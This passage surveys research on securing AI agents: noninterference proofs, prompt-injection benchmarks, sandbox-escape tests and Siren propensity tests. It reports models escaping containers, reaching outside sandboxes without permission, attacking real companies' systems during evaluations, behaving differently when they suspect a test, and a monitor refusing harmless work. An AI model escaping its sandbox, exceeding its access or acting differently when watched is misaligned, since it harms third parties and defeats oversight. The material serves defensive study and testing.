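Suppose a program always prints "done" when *h* = 0. When *h* = 1, it prints "done" 90% of the time and otherwise stops without an answer. Setting ω("done") = 1 satisfies both conditions, so the theorem permits this program. If the program printed "finished" in the remaining 10% of runs, ω would need to be at least 1 for "done" and 0.1 for "finished". These add up to 1.1, so the program would violate the condition.

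The property's full name is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It limits how different the two sets of probabilities can be. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities *d₀* and *d₁*, then

½ Σ |μ₀(*q*) − μ₁(*q*)| ≤ (*d₀* + *d₁*) / 2.

In the permitted example both sides equal 0.05. For programs that always finish, the right-hand side is 0 and the observer learns nothing.

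Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model for code and then run it. They assume nothing about what the model writes. Lean also runs the interpreter that calls the model, so the proof is about the software in use, not a simplified description of it.

A CaMeL-style agent can be written as an ordinary program in this language. To read an untrusted email, it forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks its question there, so the email never enters the main conversation. Each sensitive tool first checks the labels of its inputs. The language also has an endorsement command, and a second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot cause secrets to leak.

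The test agent, Randori, first practises its plan in a simulated world, so it can correct mistakes before reading anything an attacker wrote. If it learned from errors in the real world instead, untrusted data could influence the next version of the plan. In banking runs without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48, about as many as CaMeL without its policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the plan endorsed the file's contents.

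Removing endorsement prevents that attack but also makes such tasks impossible. In runs without attacks, the number that Qwen3.7-plus completed fell from 36 to 30. The sample is small, and the margins of error on these scores are around 20 percentage points.

The guarantee leaves out several things that matter for a real agent:

- Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are part of the program. Randori's bank and files are simulations written in the language itself.
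- The developer has to label each source correctly and put the right checks in each tool.
- A plan can endorse too much, as in the two successful attacks.
- An outcome consists of the final conversation and the result, so the theorem does not cover how long a run took.
- The model's response depends only on the current conversation. If the provider let one conversation affect another, for example through a shared memory, a forked conversation would no longer be isolated.

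The last of these is an isolation assumption, which is easy to miss because it appears only in the notation for the model's probabilities.

### Estimating an attacker's advantage

When nobody can prove noninterference for a system, researchers can still estimate how far the system falls short of it. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) does this with three games, in which an attacker tries to make an agent follow a planted instruction, reveal another customer's secret or choose a forbidden tool. It also gives the agent a harmless version of each attack text.

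Let *Y* be the agent's output and Bad(*Y*) the event that it breaks the rule. The agent is secure up to an error of ε if, for every efficient attacker,

| Pr[Bad(*Y*) given the attacker's text] − Pr[Bad(*Y*) given the harmless text] | ≤ ε.

The two texts must contain the same permitted information, so the agent may still use a document the user asked it to summarise. This is weaker than full noninterference because only one kind of event has to be equally likely with either text, and the rest of the output may change.

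The benchmark estimates the attacker's advantage from *n* pairs of runs:

advantage = (1/*n*) Σ (*Vᵢ* with attack − *Vᵢ* without attack),

where *Vᵢ* is 1 if the output of run *i* contains a marker string that stands for the violation, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second term removes violations that would have happened anyway. Alpay and Alpay also record whether each defence removed the marker before the model could read it. A defence that leaves it in place depends on the model's good behaviour.

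The experiments covered six setups on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The average advantage was 0.375 with no defence and 0.438 when the prompt marked untrusted text with delimiters and included an instruction to treat it as data. The combined defence removed every marker in advance and reduced the advantage to zero.

Each average comes from only 48 attacks, so the overall difference between delimiters and no defence amounts to three runs. The evidence that delimiters can make things worse is stronger for secrets, which leaked in 9 of 16 attacks with delimiters and 3 of 16 without. The test was easy for the combined defence, because it deleted strings that looked like the markers the benchmark counted. The benchmark would not have counted a secret leaked in different words. The definition covers every efficient attacker, but the benchmark tries only a few fixed attacks, so a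 low score does not establish that ε is small.

### A yardstick that PACE does not meet

Li and colleagues also start from noninterference, but they describe it as a yardstick and do not claim that their system, PACE, satisfies it. Let *E*(*c*, *s*) be the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out in context *c* when the secret is *s*, and let *d* measure the distance between two distributions. The yardstick is

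*d*(*E*(*c*, *s₀*), *E*(*c*, *s₁*)) ≤ δ for every context *c* and every pair of secrets *s₀* and *s₁*.

Encoding or paraphrasing the secret does not help an attacker here, because the secret still changes what goes out. But an attacker can supply endless contexts, so no finite number of test runs covers them all.

PACE therefore proves a narrower claim, which covers only the recorded routes by which data reaches a tool call. Before each call, it draws a graph of these routes. If one leads from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut it, which usually means blocking the call. A second check determines whether the user's request authorised the effect. Li and colleagues prove that a protected value cannot reach an unsafe effect along a recorded route, provided that the records are complete and the cut works as declared. The proof does not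 cover text that the model has rewritten without a traceable origin or effects that a tool hides, and refusals can still leak information.

The experiments tested a more permissive version than the theorem describes. That version can restore a call that the route check blocked if the second check approves it, and the proved separation may then be lost. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most 2.92 percentage points below that of an undefended agent. In a separate test, a search for attacks adapted to each target succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

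A smaller test of PACE's components shows why Li and colleagues loosened the design. With only the route check switched on, the part of PACE closest to noninterference, the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks and 13.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 76.8% on AgentDojo without a defence.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on vetting tools before installation. Two email tools can have the same code but different written descriptions, one telling the model to fill in a fixed template and the other telling it to include a password. If the reviewer's evidence is the same for both, a sound reviewer cannot exempt either from checks when the email is sent.

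### When an assumption is false

Suppose someone proved the guarantee for the coding agent in its container, and the host's kernel then turned out to have a flaw. The theorem would still be valid, because the guarantee is conditional on the kernel working correctly, but the developer's machine would be unprotected.

Systems that rely on labels have the same weakness, because the labels are data in memory. A plan in the LLMbda calculus can act only through its tools, so it has no direct way to attack the kernel. But a coding agent needs a shell, and a shell command that took over the kernel could change the labels or bypass the interpreter. Eisenach and colleagues list the Linux kernel among the parts that L3M has to trust, and exclude the unsandboxed version of its shell tool from the confinement argument.

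A wrong label causes a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the developer labels the project folder public, although one of its configuration files contains a password. Noninterference compares runs that differ only in values labelled secret. Because the password is labelled public, the agent can send it to the package mirror without violating the theorem.

Many systems have to infer labels, which makes such mistakes likely. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that recognises protected data by comparing fragments of text with their sources. The monitor missed a case in which a parameter had been rewritten, and it refused actions in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Looser matching would catch more rewritten data but would probably lead the monitor to block more legitimate work.

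The proof misses timing for a different reason, which is that the modelled output doesn't include it. Suppose the agent always requests version 2.1, but waits one second first if *h* = 1. The output is the same in both runs, so noninterference holds, yet whoever runs the mirror can learn *h* from the delay. The 1982 definition assumes that people can get information only through the modelled outputs, according to the slides in Purdue University's *Noninterference*. If the output included the delay, the two runs would produce (2.1, 0 seconds) and (2.1, 1 second), and the same program would fail noninterference. Someone would then have to prove that the model, the processor and the network all take the same time in both runs, which is much harder.

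A model can also draw the boundary of the system in the wrong place. A proof that OpenAI's sandboxes could connect only to the package service could have been correct, but concluding from it that the sandboxes were isolated would have required the false assumption that they could reach nothing else through that service.

A proof assistant like Lean can't find such an error, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions and has no access to the machine they describe. But the assumptions can be made easy to find. In L3M, software analyzes each main proof to determine whether it depends on an assumption about the outside world. For example, the proof that the runtime can undo a file change depends on Git returning the same bytes it saved. Eisenach and colleagues name each of these assumptions and state which observations would show it to be false, so an engineer can look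 for them on a running system.

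## Testing whether the assumptions hold

A proof assistant cannot check the machine that a proof describes, so somebody has to test the machine. Published tests of agents and their sandboxes address four different questions, whose answers are easy to confuse.

| Question | Assumption it bears on | For the coding agent in its container |
|---|---|---|
| Does the boundary enforce its policy? | The trusted parts are set up as the threat model describes | Can a command in the container connect to a third address? |
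| Could an agent break the boundary? | The trusted parts have no flaw that the agent can exploit | Could the agent take over the host's kernel? |
| Would the agent try? | The agent is not hostile to begin with | If the agent found a way to read other host files, would it use it? |
| Can outsiders steer the agent? | The model resists instructions hidden in what it reads | Would a planted page of documentation make it give away the token? |

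The container's guarantee covers every command the agent could run, so it depends on whether the boundary works and can withstand attack, regardless of what the agent tends to do. The agent's tendencies still affect how often the boundary has to stop it and how it uses the access it legitimately has.

The incidents of 2026 show that tests can reveal things they were not designed to measure. AISI was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, but it also learned what the model would do without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later examined the same runs for evidence about the model's alignment.

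### Checking that the boundary works

A script inside the sandbox can test whether a boundary enforces its policy, without a language model, by attempting things the policy forbids and reporting any that succeed. CoSAI recommends doing this before every agent run to confirm that the network and file limits are in force. Its slogan is "Security controls need unit tests", referring to the small automated checks that programmers rerun whenever their code changes.

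For the coding agent, the script would try to read a host file outside the project folder and to connect to an unapproved address. Both attempts should fail. The script should also confirm that the two permitted connections work, because a sandbox with a broken network would also fail to connect to the unapproved address.

The checks need repeating because an earlier check won't catch later changes or failures. A developer may mount an extra folder for an afternoon, or an update may alter a default. The agent may also run without its sandbox if the sandbox fails to start, as could happen with Claude Code.

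The same script can test the alerts. CoSAI wants refused actions to raise alerts that the agent cannot alter, so each forbidden attempt should produce one. Occasional unannounced tests could also measure how long staff take to stop a run, which was the weak point at OpenAI in June.

Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations after the July incidents and now requires hardened sandboxes without internet access, explicit instructions about what is in scope, and a check for ways to escape the sandbox before each run. Monitoring during the run can block an action, end the run and alert a person. Kelly, in *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs*, dates the changes to 31 August 2026.

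These checks would probably have caught Anthropic's own problem, an internet connection left open by mistake. They are less reliable against a route that nobody has thought of. At OpenAI, a script that tried to connect directly to the internet would have failed, so the sandbox would have passed the check, but the agents got out through the package service. A more useful check would also have tested what the permitted services could fetch for an agent.

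Searching the records afterwards is not a dependable substitute for testing the assumptions beforehand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missed runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and those runs included a fourth incident, from January.

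### Three axes of isolation

A single pass or fail hides which part of the isolation somebody tested. AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox therefore rates isolation on three axes:

- Tools: which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code at all.
- Host: how well the setup stops the agent from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it.
- Network: which outside systems the agent can contact.

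The coding agent has almost no isolation on the tool axis, since it can run any command. On the host axis it is isolated by a container, and on the network axis by a short list of addresses it can reach. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, the agents ran in virtual machines, which held, but they had open internet access and attacked other people's systems. Calling that exercise "sandboxed" would have been accurate, but it would have been of little use to the people whose systems were attacked.

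AISI offers three add-ons for its testing framework, Inspect, to suit different risks. One uses Docker containers, another uses Kubernetes to simulate more complex environments, and the third provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. When AISI released them in August 2025, it was mainly concerned that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure, though it was already researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes.

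The three axes do not cover whose authority an agent may use. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking would have had the same ratings whether or not the gym's server checked who owned a reservation.

### Four agents tested like operating systems

Pirch and colleagues tested whether four popular agents enforced the kinds of separation people expect from an operating system. In their comparison, the language model is an untrusted user and the software that runs it is the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls. Skills, which are instructions for combining tools and may come with their own code, correspond to programs. An operating system has to stay secure even when a user is tricked, so Pirch and colleagues require an agent to stay secure even when an attacker controls its model.

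The researchers chose the most popular GitHub project of each of four types in May 2026. OpenClaw is designed to have broad functionality, IronClaw to be secure and Nanobot to have a small code base. NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply something it would use, such as a skill, a file or a website. The attacker knew the agent's source code and default settings but had no access to the host or its hardware.

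Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to the same clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden event took place, so the result did not depend on the agent's account of what it had done. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent. Some attacks did not apply because the agent lacked the feature they targeted.

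| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and the code they run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of files, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
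| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw's results are the most useful for judging isolation. Its sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on sandboxing, yet 11 attacks succeeded overall. Most of those targeted things that the sandbox does not separate, such as one user's conversations from another's. All four agents let an attacker extract another user's data, and all four would message people they were not authorised to contact.

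IronClaw's total is low partly because it has fewer features, so four of the attacks did not apply to it. Nanobot's low total depends on its sandbox, which is off by default. Pirch and colleagues turned it on because the project's documentation recommends it. A user who kept the default would have less protection than the table suggests.

The study does not fully separate attacks that the boundary blocked from attacks that the model refused. Each attack had to persuade a real model, Qwen3.5-122B, so a failure could be either. Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most attacks still worked, some after changes to the prompt. But with GPT-5.5, the theft of another user's data did not succeed within the budget, even though IronClaw's code was unchanged and had no protection against that attack. A script that issued the forbidden tool calls directly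 would have removed this ambiguity.

### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released on 23 March 2026, is the most direct published test of whether agents can escape a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes its design and results.

The attacker is an agent that can run commands inside a Linux container, usually with full privileges there. It is told that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness the container has. It can reach the host and the internet over the network, though it has no search tool. Nobody is monitoring it, and it does not need to hide. To succeed, it must read hidden text from a file on the host.

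To make this safe, the researchers put one sandbox inside another. The container runs in a virtual machine, which serves as the host and holds the hidden text. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, and Inspect, which runs the test, stays outside both. The design relies on the virtual machine to contain the agent, so the test does not cover escapes from virtual machines.

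The 18 tasks cover three layers of the software around a container:

| Layer | Tasks | Kinds of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, which manages groups of containers | 4 | Excessive permissions, exposed secrets, weak network rules |
| Engine and runtime, which start containers and set their privileges | 8 | Unsafe settings, known flaws in the software |
| Host kernel | 6 | Poor separation of processes, known kernel flaws |

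Marchand and colleagues also exclude hardware side channels, attempts to persuade the people running the test, and flaws in specific applications. Every task has a documented weakness and a working solution, so an agent could in principle solve it. One expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. The easiest tasks take less than ten minutes and the hardest take one to two hours.

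When Marchand and colleagues built the benchmark, they assumed that each container had only the weakness they had put there, but models found four other ways out. Two used default login details that nobody had changed in the virtual machine, and two used a known kernel flaw other than the one the task was about. The researchers found these routes by reading the transcripts of successful runs, then closed them. An automatic score would have counted all four as ordinary successes.

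### The first results

Each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding in about half of their runs. They usually solved the easy tasks, which resemble mistakes developers make in practice. Both succeeded in 40% of runs on level 3 and in none on levels 4 and 5.

Five runs per task is enough to show that an escape is possible, but too few to show that it isn't. If an agent fails *n* times out of *n*, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

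(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For the five runs of a single task, *p* is about 45%. For the 25 runs in levels 4 and 5, it is about 11%, if all five tasks are equally hard. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them until one worked. The success rate also rose steadily with the token limit, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating a failure at one limit as evidence that a weakness is safe.

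The scores also partly measure persistence. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. But in 92% of its failed runs, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, whereas Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 may have been less able to escape, less persistent, or both.

CoSAI reports a similarly puzzling result from a test of nine models. Several found a documented gap in their sandbox's filter, but the newer generations did not, even though they tried standard attacks more thoroughly. CoSAI thinks safety training may have suppressed their ability to find such gaps. If so, their failure would be poor evidence that the filter is strong, since an attacker can obtain a model without that training.

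### Saturation within two months

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two weeks after AISI released the benchmark. The model solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues added the result to their paper because the benchmark could no longer distinguish the strongest models.

Some of the improvement came from a larger token budget. The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. But Mythos Preview was also clearly better at escaping. It failed in 14 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in 30 or more with the same budget.

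In all 14 of those failures, the agent had crashed its own sandbox and could not continue. The researchers counted crashes as failures because a crash would attract attention in a real deployment. That is reasonable for measuring escapes, but a company might still consider an attack that took down its server successful.

### Known flaws and unknown ones

The chance that an agent escapes from a particular machine has two factors:

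P(escape) = P(the machine has a usable flaw) × P(the agent finds and exploits it, given that it exists).

SandboxEscapeBench fixes the first factor at 1 by putting a flaw in every container. A perfect score therefore does not show that an agent can escape from a well-maintained machine, which should have none of the 18 weaknesses. A low score would also not rule out escape through an undiscovered flaw.

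The second factor also differs for unknown flaws. Public descriptions and working exploits exist for all the flaws in the benchmark, and models may have learned them in training. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed flaw. In a separate experiment, telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, so finding a flaw and exploiting it are partly separate skills.

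noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting older software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The rebuilt version still uses flaws that somebody has already found, so the 39% score doesn't estimate how well the model would do against an unexamined system.

Marchand and colleagues chose known flaws because a fixed set lets them compare models under the same conditions. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Both choices make the benchmark useful for tracking ability over time. For a developer choosing a sandbox, the more useful result is that models easily exploited common mistakes. Marchand and colleagues advise treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,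 which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, a standard the coding agent's container does not meet.

### A network with no planted flaw

A test for unknown weaknesses has to let the agent find its own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes such a test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no planted route through it. Both models compromised it in every completed run, without human help.

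Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. In April, the best result was Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had not expected such fast progress.

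The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and finding flaws, but succeeded at evading detection only 52% of the time, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

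Breaking into a network is a different task from breaking out of a sandbox, but the result is relevant to any threat model that excludes unknown flaws. Such a threat model assumes that an agent will not find routes the builders did not intend, and the AI models found such routes in this network. If they had failed, that would have been much weaker evidence that the assumption holds. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the models that got out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July.

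### Would the agent try?

If an agent can break out of its sandbox, the remaining protection is that it may choose not to. Anthropic tests this with Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test as a shift from asking whether a model can escape to asking whether it will. Siren gives the agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment.

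*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the fullest account of Siren's setup and figures. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 flawed sandboxes, built from containers, gVisor, virtual machines and Linux process separation. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency or include a request to search for something, but they never direct or permit the agent to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one, much as in SandboxEscapeBench.

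Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification, which it calls misaligned use. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6 to 1.6%. That rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Which rate matters depends on what the sandbox protects. If the threat model counts any access outside the sandbox as an escape, the relevant rate for the newer models is 21 to 32%. An agent that opens a private file and then decides not to use it has still read the file, and its contents may be on the model provider's servers. The lower figures are more relevant to deliberate damage.

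Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and included instructions to stop and report if they lacked permission. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and used Claude Code's auto mode to check actions before they ran. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

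These results are encouraging for an honest agent, which may not have known where its limits were. They are less relevant to an agent following an attacker's instructions, because Siren's scenarios tempt the model with something useful for its own task. Anthropic cautions that the rates do not carry over to real use and that the measures do not replace a properly configured and patched sandbox. It has not fully established why the newer models behave better.

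### When the model suspects a test

A test of what a model is inclined to do assumes that the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. That assumption is becoming harder to defend because models increasingly recognise tests. In an internal audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

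cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic did not report how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a test result is too high or too low, or by how much.

A simple calculation shows how much could depend on it. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *r₁* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and *r₀* its rate in the others. The test measures

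*r* = *s* *r₁* + (1 − *s*) *r₀*.

Suppose the measured rate of misbehavior is 1.6% and the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in 2.8% of the remaining runs. If it is suspicious in 90% of runs, that figure rises to 16%. These are worst cases, and the 43% comes from a different set of tests, but they show that a low measured rate is reassuring only if suspicion is rare or has little effect.

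A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models attacked real companies partly because they believed everything around them was simulated. Suspicion might make a model more cautious in a test of its honesty and more reckless in a test of its hacking, so a single correction for suspicion would not work for both.

### One injection attempt or a hundred

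The results of testing whether outsiders can steer an agent depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. On Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% with a single attempt and 5 to 6% with 100 adaptive attempts.

It is tempting to attribute the increase to the attacker's ingenuity, but repetition alone could explain it. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be

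1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

which is more than Anthropic observed. Part of the difference may be rounding, since a single-attempt rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4%. Another possibility is that success is concentrated in a few situations. Suppose attacks never work in nine scenarios out of ten, and work 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts would now succeed in about 6.3% of scenarios.

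The published figures therefore do not show how much adaptation helps. Measuring that would require a comparison with 100 repetitions that do not adapt. AgentSecBench cannot provide that comparison either, because it uses only a few fixed attacks. An adaptive test is still a better indication of what a determined attacker could achieve, but it gives only a lower limit, because a more skilful attacker might do better with the same number of attempts.

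The attack success rate to use in a threat model depends on how the attacker reaches the agent. Someone who plants an instruction in public package documentation may never learn how each agent responded, but many agents could read the page. If 10,000 agents each read it once and the attack works 0.1% of the time, it would succeed about ten times. Someone who files bug reports against one company's project can watch how its agent responds and change the wording each time, so the success rate for adaptive attacks is more appropriate.

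The operator may be able to limit the number of attempts. In the example where one scenario in ten is vulnerable, cutting the attacker off after ten attempts would reduce the chance of success from 6.3% to just under 1%. That only works if somebody notices the failed attempts, and a model that ignores a malicious instruction without reporting it may not trigger an alert.
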